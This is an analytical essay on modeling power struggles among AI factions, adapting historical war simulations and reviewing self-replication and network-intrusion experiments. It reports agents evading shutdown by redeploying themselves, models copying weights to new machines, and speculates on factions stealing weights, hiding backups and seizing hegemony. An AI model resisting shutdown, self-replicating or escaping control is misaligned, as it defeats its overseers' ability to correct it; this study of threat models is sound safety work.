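*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to a threat of termination. Version 1.5 of the report, from Shanghai AI Laboratory in February 2026, covers 21 model variants. Each agent ran a service on a cluster of machines it could already access, with instructions to keep the service available. An automated process kept shutting down the service's instances. To succeed fully, the agent had to set up a separate deployment that this process would not touch.

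Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped the shutdowns in 70% of runs, the best result, and 14 of the 21 variants never escaped. Eighteen variants started at least one extra instance in some runs, but many kept adding instances to the deployment that was being shut down. Some also made far more copies than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of runs but escaped the shutdowns in only 40%. In a simulation, such an agent would have a high copying rate but waste much of the compute it occupied.

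Liu and colleagues gave their agents access and a reason to copy themselves but did not ask them to break in anywhere, while Air and colleagues explicitly ordered theirs to break in and copy themselves. Neither experiment shows how often a model would try to replicate without such a setup. Because the experiments measured different things and Liu and colleagues tested older models, their lower scores do not contradict the 81% for Opus 4.6.

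*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found two 2025 studies of autonomous replication with conflicting results. Air and colleagues gave agents direct access to the target machine and report a 70% success rate for one model. *RepliBench*, by Black and colleagues, tested five models on 86 tasks and found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though the models succeeded at many component tasks and were improving rapidly.

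Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative", the label they assign when findings of similar strength conflict. Their review appeared in October 2026, but they stopped searching for studies in August 2025 and so did not include the Palisade experiment. That experiment fills one gap by combining breaking in, copying and repeating in a single process. It does not show whether replication could continue against real defenses.

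### What sustained replication would still need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides replication into component abilities that include obtaining the weights, running them on new machines and acquiring money or compute. *RepliBench* adds staying on those machines for long periods. A model whose weights are public can skip obtaining them. A breakaway group of a company's best models would have to steal its own weights and would probably need more specialized hardware to run them.

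*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, found that during long operations models had trouble retaining context and making decisions in groups.

A population keeps growing only if each copy produces more than one successor before it disappears. Suppose each copy tries to replicate once an hour and succeeds a third of the time, adding one copy. The population then grows as long as fewer than a third of the copies disappear each hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so losses might be low enough on undefended machines like theirs. But only a small fraction of internet-reachable servers have suitable chips, so K may limit this route to growth more than the copying rate does.

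A modeler should therefore give breakaway groups a small K and a high loss rate by default, and test more favorable values in separate runs. Using the 81% success rate as a general copying rate would assume that easy targets never run out.

### Whether more compute brings more than proportional power

So far, a faction with twice the compute has had twice the instances and twice the power. Epoch AI, a research organization, argues that its output would more than double. The extra compute can run more copies, but it can also train a better model, which makes every copy more productive. Epoch AI writes output as

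output = I × T^c

where I is the compute used to run the model, T the compute used to train it, and c the strength of the trade-off between the two. If c is 1, a tenfold increase in training compute lets a faction do the same work with a tenth of the running compute. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling both T and I then yields four times the output.

This means that even a modest lead in compute can make an attack likely. Suppose one faction holds 60% of the compute, its only rival holds 40%, and both divide it between training and running in the same way. The ratio of compute is 1.5, well below the threshold of 2.2 at which an attack becomes likely. But if c is 1, the ratio of output is 1.5 squared, or 2.25, which is above the threshold.

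| Value of c | Share of compute at which the leader reaches 2.2 times the rival's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 60% |

Epoch AI says that the trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude, and that beyond some amount, more training brings no further improvement on a given task. It adds that rising output could lower prices and reduce the gain. In a conflict, it is also unclear whether output turns into usable force, since coordination losses may grow with the number of instances.

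Epoch AI also describes a simplified economy in which AIs make computer chips and reinvest everything they produce. Each doubling of the chip stock raises the stock's growth rate by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Chips are the only input in this economy, and they never wear out. A real data center also needs electricity, cooling and buildings, and chip factories need machines and materials from many suppliers. If a faction doubles its chips but can power only 20% more chips than before, its usable compute rises by 20%. If c is 1, its output then rises by 44%, compared with 300% if it could power all its chips.

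To include these bottlenecks, a modeler can set K to the lowest of three limits: the number of instances the faction's chips can run, the number it can power, and the number its human suppliers can maintain. K then rises only when the lowest of these limits rises. If a fifth of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, K halves in about three years. A faction that conquers its rivals but loses the cooperation of its suppliers could therefore end up weaker.

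In Lo and Zhao's model, a shrinking human population similarly weakens AI growth when AI lineages cannot restore themselves. This dependence stops protecting humans once AI systems can maintain and expand their own hardware.

In a contest lasting days, hardware hardly changes, so increasing returns matter mostly through the models that factions have already trained. Over years, increasing returns could turn a small lead in compute into hegemony, but only if chips, power and suppliers keep up. A simulation should vary c and the growth of K independently, because a fast-growing K with c at zero and a fixed K with c at 1 can both produce a single winner, for different reasons.

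## Replacing the territorial map with a network of access

A faction's share of compute threatens a rival only if the faction can reach that rival. In state-system simulations, the map determines which rivals a state can reach. It also forces the state to divide its strength among several fronts and reduces what it gains from distant land. An AI faction would attack mostly through computer networks, so a modeler has to replace each of these effects or drop it.

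### How states divide their force

A state that has grown by conquest can border many others. In Cederman's model, each state spreads 15% of its resources evenly over all its fronts and shifts the other 85% toward strong opponents and recent fighting.

In Cederman's example, a state has 50 mobile units and five neighbors, which hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units. In the previous step it fought the neighbors with 15 and 25. Those two have 40 units between them, so the state sends 15/40 of its mobile force (18.75 units) against the first and 25/40 (31.25 units) against the second, which leaves no mobile units for the other three neighbors.

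For each quiet front, the program calculates how much the state could send if that neighbor also attacked. Against the neighbor with 10 units, the state could send 10/(40 + 10) of its mobile force, or 10 units. The same formula gives 16.7 units against the neighbor with 20 and 21.4 against the one with 30, but the paper prints 20 and 30.

The five amounts add up to about 98, nearly twice what the state has. The rule assumes that at most one new attack will start, so the same reserves can deter several neighbors at once. When no front is active, the whole mobile force counts on every front. The neighbor with 30 units therefore faces 50 mobile units in peacetime and only 21.4 while the state fights the other two.

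### How much geography explains

A model fitted to history gives some idea of how much the map affects the results. *Simulating Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (Madge, Colavizza and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds a model that Turchin and colleagues published in 2013. The model divides Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometers, each with a land type and an average elevation, and runs from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Fighting takes place across the borders of farming squares, and military techniques spread outward from the steppes. The test is how well the model predicts the share of time each square belonged to a large state.

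Turchin's full model accounts for 65% of the variance in the historical data. Removing elevation lowers that to 48%, so terrain matters a good deal. The place where military techniques started matters more than terrain. When the modelers scattered the techniques at random, the model no longer predicted anything.

The rebuilt version fitted the data about as well as the original. However, it allows some impossible attacks because it checks distances instead of routes. Coastal squares can attack one another by sea if the straight line between them is short enough, so the rules would allow an attack from the Caspian Sea on the Persian Gulf, although no ship could make the trip. Madge and colleagues think this rarely matters because the range of sea attacks stays small.

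Geography also limits how far a winner can expand. In *The Strategy of Conquest*, Dziubinski, Goyal and Minarsch model kingdoms that fight along a network of shared borders, and find that the network's connectivity limits the size of an empire. Cederman's model includes a loss-of-strength gradient, the fall in an actor's usable power with distance from its center, which is implemented by reducing the tax from distant provinces. Cederman's preliminary experiments suggest that this gradient plays a very important part in slowing conquest.

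The numerical values of these results don't carry over to AI factions. But a modeler who deletes the map removes one of the main limits on conquest, and part of what made such models match history. If a run without a map ends in hegemony, that may be only because this limit is missing.

### Nodes, links and barriers

A network can take the place of the grid. Its nodes are the things a faction needs: data centers, chip plants, power supplies, and users who pay for its work or act on its advice. A link means that a faction can reach a node, either with authorization (it owns the node, rents it or has an account there) or without it (it knows of a flaw in the software, holds a stolen password or has help from someone inside).

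Unlike a border, which France and Spain necessarily share, a link can run one way: one faction may be able to enter another's data center without being exposed in return. A link can also disappear within minutes, when an operator changes a password or repairs a flaw. Capturing one node can open others far away if it stores the passwords for them.

The closest thing an AI faction has to a capital is the system that manages permissions. A rival that controlled this system could lock the faction out of all its data centers at once, wherever they are.

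Physical distance matters little to an attacker on such a network, as the Palisade demonstration across three continents showed. How hard a node is to reach depends on its security, the permissions it requires and its bandwidth. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy at a gigabit per second, but about nine days at a hundredth of that speed. Capping a data center's outgoing traffic therefore works like added distance against anyone trying to steal the weights stored there.

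The simplest network version of the loss-of-strength gradient counts barriers instead of squares:

usable force = F × p^n

F is the force a faction sends, p is the chance of getting past one barrier, and n is the number of barriers on the easiest route. If p is 80%, about half of the force is usable behind three barriers and about a tenth behind ten. These are averages over many attempts, since a single attempt either gets through or fails. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently. If all ten run the same faulty software, an attacker who gets past one gets past them all, and the average usable share is 80%.

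Some barriers block access completely, as when a data center has no outside connection and a faction has nobody on site. Cederman and Girardin show that a sharp cutoff in reach changes how an actor should organize itself. They compare a capital that taxes every province directly with one that works through a chain of intermediaries. When the capital's strength falls by a constant proportion with each step of distance, direct rule always brings in more. When its strength stays at 100% up to some distance and then drops to zero, intermediaries can be better for a large state. For example, if each level of the chain passes on 80% of its income and the capital can reach three steps, direct rule is better for a state that extends up to four steps from the capital in each direction, and the chain is better from five steps on.

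An AI faction might face the same choice. It can run open systems from the center, but to use an isolated one it needs a person or a separate group of instances inside it. Such a group could also break away more easily, because the center cannot easily watch it or switch it off.

### A test of reach

Links that require breaking in are the hardest to specify, because they depend on the attacker's skill as well as the defender's precautions. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides some evidence. In tests reported in December 2026, two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had fairly strong security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April the institute had reported the first model to complete an attack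 on a much easier network, one that was small and weakly defended.

The conditions favored the attackers. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would work against a company whose security team was watching, or how long the intruder could stay.

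The jump from no successes to success in every completed run suggests that links can open suddenly. A reasonable rule gives each node a security level and each faction a skill level, and makes the chance of a break-in rise steeply once skill exceeds security, much as Cederman's chance of attack rises near the superiority threshold. A faction with one better AI model could then gain access to many nodes at once. It could also use that model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, so an upgrade should raise the security of its nodes as well, perhaps after a delay.

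The modeler can give nodes without active defenders a high default chance of a break-in. The test gives no figure for defended nodes, so the modeler should try a wide range, such as 5%, 30% and 80%.

### Hardware still has a location

A faction can move its weights to another continent in hours, but it cannot move a data center. Every chip sits in some state's territory and depends on a local power grid. The government there can cut off the electricity, seize the machines or order the operator to shut them down, and software security cannot prevent this. In a war between states, missiles and bombs can also hit data centers and power stations, and distance affects which ones they can reach.

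The adapted model therefore needs two layers. The network of access determines which factions can attack a node through software. A much simpler map records which state each node is in, so that a state's decision affects all the nodes on its territory at once. The map matters more for chip plants than for data centers, because a faction that loses its only chip supplier may wait years for a replacement.

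Suppose one faction has 50 units of power and its rival has 20, a ratio of 2.5. If 60% of the leader's compute is in one country and that country's government shuts it down, the leader has 20 units left and no advantage. Hidden backups would preserve its weights but wouldn't restore the lost power. A faction that spreads its hardware over five countries is safer from any one government, but it has to keep all five content.

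A government may also be unwilling to act because its own economy depends on the faction's services. The modeler can give each state a chance of intervening that falls as its dependence grows. If that chance reaches zero in every state, the location of the faction's hardware no longer limits what the faction can do.

### When every faction can reach every other

Suppose that better models open so many links that every faction can attack every other. The effects pull in opposite directions.

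Weak factions lose their buffers when every faction can reach every other. For example, if three factions with 48, 24 and 12 units of power stand in a line in that order, the strongest can reach only the middle one. Both neighboring pairs have a power ratio of 2.0, too low for an attack to be likely. If all three can reach one another, the strongest can attack the weakest at a ratio of 4.0. If it wins and can use everything it captures, it will have 60 units against the middle faction's 24, a ratio of 2.5, and the middle faction is likely to be attacked next.

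But a wider reach also lets distant factions help the defender. Suppose a faction with 48 units borders one with 20, a ratio of 2.4, so an attack is almost certain. A third faction with 12 units is too far away to help. Once it can reach the fight, the defenders have 32 units together, the ratio falls to 1.5, and an attack becomes very unlikely. The first example could also turn out differently, because its two weaker factions together have 36 units against 48.

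Such balancing coalitions need their own rule. In Cederman's preliminary trials with strictly defensive alliances, the system became calmer and large wars no longer occurred. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* and similar work suggest other ways to set up the problem. A modeler could also adapt the rule in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks* (2025), where each country divides its power between attacking enemies and supporting friends, and may sacrifice a friend's safety if it gains more elsewhere. Under this kind of rule, a faction linked to a threatened one can help it but may choose not to.

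Each faction must also guard against more rivals. The size of this burden depends on the allocation rule. For example, a faction with 100 units, 15 fixed and 85 mobile, could face four equally strong rivals or nineteen.

| Force available on each front | 4 rivals | 19 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Cederman's rule, all fronts quiet | 88.8 | 85.8 |
| Cederman's rule, fighting on all fronts | 25.0 | 5.3 |
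| Fighting on all fronts, with half of the force on each front also usable on the others | 62.5 | 52.6 |

Under Cederman's rule, a faction's whole mobile force is counted on every quiet front, so extra rivals barely weaken it until they attack. This assumes at most one new attack at a time, which is doubtful when nineteen rivals can all see the same weakness. A more cautious rule would make a faction hold reserves against several attacks at once.

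The last row of the table uses an idea from *Interconnected Contests* (2025), in which two players fight on several battlefields and can use part of the force from one battlefield on connected ones. This suits software better than armies, because a flaw found in one program works against every rival that runs it, and a repair protects every machine that installs it. If half of the force carries over, going from four rivals to nineteen reduces a faction's strength on each front by only about a sixth.

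Two of Cederman's other rules matter more once the network is dense. The first presents possible targets at random, one per step, so a faction with nineteen rivals would take about nineteen steps to come across the weakest. An AI faction could presumably compare them all, so the rule should let it pick the best target within reach. The second rule determines who wins. In Cederman's model, an attacker with half the defender's force has practically no chance. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (2024) instead uses a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources spent on the contest, so the same attacker would win a third of the time. Under a lottery, opening the network also exposes strong factions to weak ones.

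Factions might also start more fights than is good for them. In *A Noncooperative Model of Contest Network Formation* (2019), players choose whom to fight and how much to spend on each contest. In the stable outcome, everyone generally fights everyone, although any two players would be better off dropping the contest between them. Starting a contest looks profitable because the player ignores that the new opponent will fight back. Factions that anticipated retaliation might show more restraint.

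### Cyberworld

Cyberworld is an existing model for studying whether hegemons arise in cyberspace. Its actors are states, each with a certain wealth. Two states can cooperate, which makes both richer, or fight, with each trying to take the other's wealth. Bradbury explains in *Cyberworld 1 1.2.0* that the modeler can represent different environments, such as land, sea or cyberspace, by changing the function that turns wealth into a chance of victory.

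Brizhinev, Ryan and Bradbury (2018), in *Modelling Hegemonic Power Transition in Cyberspace*, found that hegemons, meaning states with predominant influence but not necessarily control of the whole system, emerged in cyberspace too. These hegemons were at the extreme end of a continuous range of power and lifetimes rather than a separate kind of state. Hegemony depended on how hard it was to gain power as wealth increased and on how much the states cooperated. Brizhinev and colleagues conclude that cyberspace is less suited to hegemony than the traditional domains are, because power is more diffuse and cooperation is easier there.

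The Strategist's *Modelling the Trump effect* describes in more detail how cooperation affected runs tuned to the physical domains. Each run began with 20 equal states. With little cooperation, one long-lived hegemon emerged, and its challengers usually failed. With more cooperation, hegemons were richer but did not last as long, and more middle powers challenged them. Total wealth was also much greater.

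Cyberworld shows that a model can produce hegemons even when no actor starts with an advantage. Its conclusion about cyberspace is less reliable for AI factions because it assumes that power is diffuse and cooperation is easy. If doubling a faction's compute more than doubles its output, as Epoch AI argues, factions may gain power more easily as they grow richer, which would favor a hegemon. Rival factions may also have less reason to cooperate than states that trade with one another.

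Easy cooperation can also produce blocs. *Predicting the trajectory of the evolving international cyber regime* models how states form ties over cyber security and predicts two blocs, led by the two states with the greatest capacity for cyber conflict. The prediction depends on how much states value trade and on whether the strongest seek to cooperate with each other. In a simulation of AI factions, two such blocs could deter each other for a long time, or the stronger could attack as soon as its advantage passed the threshold. To separate the effects of reach and cooperation, a modeler can start the same factions on networks with 10%, 50% and 100% of the possible links, then repeat each set of runs with coalitions switched off.

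## Setting the speeds of growth, attack, defense and alliance

A network of access determines which factions can attack or help one another, but not how long attacking or helping takes. State-system simulations can mostly ignore these durations. A step in Cederman's model has no fixed length, and the final map would be the same whether the modeler called a step a week or a year.

Multiplying every rate in a model by the same number changes when events happen, but not which events happen or their order. If the two factions in the copying example doubled every 6 and 8 minutes instead of every 6 and 8 hours, they would fill their shared compute in about 58 minutes and still split it 84 to 16. A war among AI factions that ran a thousand times faster than a human war in every respect would leave the same survivors. Speed changes the outcome only when some processes speed up more than others, so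 each process needs its own rate.

### What speeds up and what stays slow

Current figures exist for some of these speeds. In a 2026 essay on whether power will end up with one AI or many, Beren Millidge estimates that training a successor model takes three to six months. Nvidia has announced a chip system for 2027, but in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Nesov expects companies to install only a fraction of it by the end of 2028 and most of it in 2029. Most of the other figures come from experiments and examples in earlier sections.

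| Process | Present figure | What could keep it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | A little over two hours for one terabyte at a gigabit per second | Bandwidth, free chips |
| Attack | 30 to 60 minutes to break into an easy server and install a model | Finding a way into a defended system |
| Defense | A median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion | Finding every flaw, testing repairs |
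| Negotiation | No measurement for rival factions | Checking promises, human approval |
| Training a successor | Three to six months | Compute, experiments |
| Building hardware | About two years from a system's announced date to most of its installation | Factories, power, construction |
| Human decisions | Minutes for an emergency order, years between elections | Law, disagreement, trust |

The attack figure is for an undefended server whose location the agent already knew, and the defense figure is for companies staffed by people. Dividing one by the other would exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because AI defenders could detect an intrusion much faster than people do, and an attack on an alert rival could take weeks to plan.

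AI systems think more slowly than their processors calculate. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and larger models are slower. Millidge points out that older arguments about runaway self-improvement assumed an AI would think at billions of steps per second. Today's models are still much faster than human speech, but this doesn't give modelers a single speed advantage to apply to every process.

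### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of unequal speeds to estimate whether the first powerful AI system that seeks power would eliminate its rivals. It has no map and no stock of compute. One system, the leader, starts to develop first, and a second follows after a lag. As soon as each is able to act, the leader prepares an attack and the follower prepares a defense. The leader ends up alone if

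attack time < lag + defense time

The time a system needs before it can act at all does not appear, because it is the same for both and cancels out.

Nobody knows these three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical cases, which one can read in days:

| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance of a single winner |
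|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (standard deviation 3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3% |

In the second case, the follower finishes its defense on average 18 days after the leader becomes able to act, which is 12 days before the attack is ready. The combined standard deviation is about 4.4 days, so the leader would need an unusually fast attack, an unusually long lag, or both to strike before the defense is finished.

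The second case also shows that faster defense isn't enough to protect a follower that needs just as long as before to catch up. Suppose better models speed up attack and defense equally, but the lag stays at 15 days because it depends on training. At 1.8 times the original speed, an attack takes 16.7 days and a defense 1.7, so the two sides are even. At ten times the original speed, an attack takes three days and the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag also shrank tenfold, the follower would be as safe as at the original speed.

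Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model leaves out much of what a state-system simulation contains. It has only two systems, both know which is ahead, and an attack succeeds if and only if the defense is unfinished. The two systems meet once and cannot bargain.

The 0.3% chance of a single winner understates the risk because it assumes only one encounter. If every new generation of models repeated the contest on the same terms, the chance of a single winner would reach about 26% after 100 independent encounters. A simulation with thousands of steps has to specify whether a completed defense lasts forever, as in the original model, or only until the attacker finds a new flaw.

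Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend excluding bargaining. They argue that a follower has little reason to make concessions, since the leader could accept them and attack later with even more power. They allow that large gains from trade might change this. A reader of their draft, *The Polarity Problem*, replied that AI systems might be able to make agreements they cannot break. The same reader expected more realistic models to favor the leader further, because the leader could use its information and resources in more ways than a single attack.

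Some of the paper's own extensions favor the follower. When systems weigh risks instead of attacking automatically, a heavy penalty for a failed attack can deter the leader. Uncertainty about who is ahead also makes defense more attractive, since a system that wrongly believes it is leading may lose everything while preparing to attack. With more than two systems, one that wants to be the sole survivor must strike each rival before that rival's lag and defense time run out. If it had an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals, it would defeat them all only about 35% of the time, though software flaws shared among the rivals would raise that figure.

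### Giving attackers a chance of surprise

Defense time is hard to set because when both sides find more flaws, the attacker can benefit before the defender does. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who argue that offense may have the advantage when both sides invest little and defense when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has ten equally hard flaws. If each side finds one at random, there is a 10% chance that the defender has repaired the one the attacker found. If each finds five, the chance that the defender has repaired all five that the attacker found is 0.4%. If both find all ten, the defender blocks every attack. Defense time should therefore measure how long it takes to repair nearly everything an attacker could find, not just one flaw.

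Cederman's rules prevent an attacker from gaining anything by surprise, because every victim of an unprovoked attack gets one step to respond before it can lose anything. A battle can change the map only when both sides are fighting, and the victim starts to fight in the step after the attack.

An adapted model can give each attack a preparation time and each defender a response time. If the attack arrives before the defender can respond, the program counts only the force already in place on that front. In the earlier example of a faction with 100 units and four rivals, 88.75 units count on a quiet front under Cederman's rule. If the mobile reserve cannot respond in time, only the 3.75 fixed units count. A rival attacking with 40 units would then outnumber the defender by more than ten to one, instead of being outnumbered by more than two to one.

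This is an extreme case, since many software defenses run continuously and need no time to move into place. A modeler can let half or three quarters of the reserve respond instantly and see whether surprise still determines the winner. A large first-strike advantage should improve the attacker's chances and also lead to more wars, because it makes peace harder to keep.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out the condition. Let one side's chance of winning be p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second, and let the two sides' costs of war be c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack if

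p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

If the first to strike wins 70% of the time, the left side is 0.4, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.2 when each side's cost is 0.1. Both sides would still prefer a fair division to a war that starts with simultaneous attacks, but each does better by attacking while the other keeps the agreement. Repeated dealings do not help if the first betrayal eliminates the victim. For AI factions, they could still help if backups survive and someone can restart them with enough compute to retaliate.

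Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every peaceful agreement. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same technology until then. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of possible deals and make other causes of war more dangerous.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Faster growth can start a war even if nobody gains from surprise. In Fearon's argument about preventive war, two sides divide something valuable in every period and agree about their chances of winning a war. One side is about to become stronger. It would like to avoid war by promising to treat the declining side well later, but nobody can force it to keep that promise once it is strong enough to demand more.

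Let p1 be the riser's chance of winning a war now and p2 its chance from the next period on. Let δ be the weight that both sides give the next period relative to the present one, and suppose that war destroys a share c of the stake in every later period as well as the current one. The declining side fights now if

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)

For example, suppose the riser's present chance is 50%, δ is 0.9 and c is 0.1. The stake is worth 1 per period, so holding it forever is worth 10 after discounting. The declining side can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period from fighting now, or 4 in total. The best peace offer is the entire stake in the first period, followed by whatever the declining side could still get by fighting later.

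| Riser's later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.00 | 1 + 3.15 = 4.15 | The riser can buy peace |
| 60% | 4.00 | 1 + 2.70 = 3.70 | The declining side attacks |

The dividing line is at about 56.7%. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects an attack later.

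Fearon's printed formula has c(1 − δ)² on the right-hand side instead, because he counts the cost of war as a one-time loss. When δ is 0.9, losing 0.1 in every period equals losing 1 once, and with that conversion the two formulas agree. Entering 0.1 as a one-time cost would cut the cost of war to a tenth and lower the dividing line to about 55.7%. The results for 55% and 60% would stay the same, but a rise to 56% would lead to war. A recurring cost suits the permanent loss of chips or power stations, and a one-time cost suits damage that suppliers can quickly repair.

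Rearranging the condition shows how speed enters. The declining side fights if the riser's chance of winning increases in one period by more than

(p1 + c)(1 − δ)/δ

With the same numbers, this limit is 6.7 percentage points. If a period lasts a year, the riser can use that year's stake to compensate the other faction for any smaller increase. If the factions are equally patient but the shift happens in a day, the riser can offer only one day's stake before it becomes stronger, so the limit falls to about 0.017 percentage points and a five-point rise no longer leaves room for a deal.

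Patience is therefore one of the rates the simulation has to set. If AI factions discounted the next day as heavily as states discount the next year, the limit would stay at 6.7 points. If they plan for decades while their power shifts daily, faster negotiation alone will not prevent war, because the rising faction still cannot commit to handing over future income, even though the factions may agree on terms within seconds.

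A rising side can transfer or limit the source of its new strength instead of paying out of its income. In Fearon's example, European states that gained territory allowed their rivals compensating gains. A rising AI faction could hand over chips or postpone a training run, if its rivals could verify this. It could not reliably hand over an algorithm, because it might keep a copy. An agreement that ends in fusion would require still more trust or better verification.

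Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same argument to conflict between people and AI systems. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous, because rational actors can sometimes bargain their way through a smooth change. Even a compromise that lets an AI improve itself a little is difficult, because it also shifts power slightly. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common mechanism behind preventive wars, first-strike attacks and disputes over things that affect future power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that states' inability to commit to an agreement creates a significant risk of war before one of them builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

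None of this can happen in Cederman's model, because no state looks ahead. Two equal neighbors stay at peace even if one is about to double its strength. To include preventive war, a modeler can let each faction forecast its rivals' chances of winning one period ahead and attack when Fearon's condition holds, even if the current ratio of force is well below 2.2. The forecasts should contain errors, since Goldstein notes that AI capabilities are hard to measure. A faction could then start a war because it overestimates a rival's growth, or stay at peace because it underestimates that growth.

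German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and this made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon says it is hard to argue that the fear produced the war by itself. A modeler could therefore make Fearon's condition raise the probability of attack instead of making an attack certain.

### The time an alliance needs

A weak faction that sees a rival growing can look for allies instead of attacking. According to research that Goldstein cites, a rapid shift in power is dangerous partly because it leaves less time to find them.

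Millidge expects alliances to be the main obstacle to a single winner if no AI gains a decisive advantage at the start. He compares the situation to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more territory supports more science and soldiers, which bring in still more territory. Against computer opponents, a player's early lead often grows until the player wins. Human opponents recognize the danger and combine against the leader, and their shifting alliances tend to settle into two blocs of similar strength. A leading AI might likewise defeat any one rival but lose to several together.

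The comparison depends on fast communication. Millidge notes that players in such a game can talk to one another instantly, whereas historical empires could not. AI factions might exchange messages even faster than players, but an alliance also needs time to notice the threat, check its members' promises and move its forces. Suppose noticing takes ten days, negotiation one day and human approval three days. Cutting the negotiation to a minute shortens the total only from fourteen days to about thirteen.

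An adapted model should therefore include separate delays for noticing a threat, agreeing to respond and acting, and count allied force only after all three have passed. If each faction needs its owner's permission to join, the coalition can't act until the slowest owner whose help is essential has agreed. Whether a late coalition can still stop a leader also depends on what the leader gains from its early victories.

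### Limits from training and hardware

Millidge argues that slow training and construction make a runaway leader unlikely. To pull decisively ahead through self-improvement, an AI would need to double its capability in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. If training a successor takes four months and the lead is six, the leader completes only one extra cycle before its rival reaches the same starting point. Millidge also thinks returns to research effort probably diminish, which would let competitors gradually catch up. He leans only weakly toward this view, because AI systems might learn without full retraining, and engineers can improve the software around a model much faster than the model itself.

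An attack may require a smaller lead than Millidge's argument suggests. If capability translated directly into force, a leader would pass Cederman's threshold of 2.2 once it was 1.14 doublings ahead. That is a lead of eight months if capability doubles every seven months, or four months if it doubles every three and a half.

These two doubling times match a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon used to double every seven months and has doubled about every three and a half months for models released from 2024 on, though the faster rate could be an artifact. Time horizon does not measure military force, so the conversion to a lead in months is only an illustration. If faster progress also halved the time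 the follower needed to catch up, the lead measured in doublings would not change.

Evidence from AI companies in 2026 also suggests that research is getting faster. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers about two to four times as productive. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold. METR warns that the productivity estimates need a great deal of caution and that code output is hard to convert into research progress. In a survey in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its surrounding software.

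A fourfold increase in research speed makes the whole cycle less than four times faster, because training takes as long as before. Suppose a new model takes six months of research and four months of training. Research that is four times faster cuts the cycle from ten months to five and a half, and infinitely fast research would still leave four. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written when Mythos was new, Todd judged that AI was clearly helping researchers, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

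More efficient training could remove part of this limit. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model with public weights, using about 50 times less computation. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. With the same saving, a four-month run would take about two and a half days on the same chips. Companies might instead use the saving to train larger models, and they would still need time for experiments and later training. But Magic's result makes three to six months a poor choice for a fixed minimum.

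Slow training also protects a leader from competition. A rival that needs four months to train an equally good model is exposed for that long, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model it loses if the leader can attack sooner. Millidge's argument counts against a leader that must complete several generations before it can win. The argument is weaker if one generation is enough, as it was in the UK AI Security Institute's test on a network without active defenders.

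A modeler can include three separate delays. Changes to instructions, memory and tools could take effect within hours or days. A new model could take six months by default, with additional simulation runs that shorten this to one month and to three days. New hardware could take two years. In a week-long conflict, the factions fight with the chips they already have and mostly with their existing models. Over ten years, under the same rules, a follower can train many new models and build its own data centers.

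### How techniques spread

A lead also ends when a rival copies what made the leader strong. In Cederman's model, every state has the same 0.001 chance per step of adopting the new military technique, however many of its neighbors already have it. With 66 states and no conquests, the first would adopt it after about 15 steps on average and the last after nearly 4,800. Wars tend to break out between those points, when some states have the technique and their neighbors do not.

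In the published version, Cederman concludes that the model's realistic pattern of war sizes depends on technological change, so how fast technology spreads is an important assumption. AI factions could copy software techniques from publications, stolen files or a rival's attacks. If the chance of adoption rose to 0.1 per step, the average wait for the last of the 66 to adopt would fall to about 46 steps, leaving an early adopter far less time to use its advantage.

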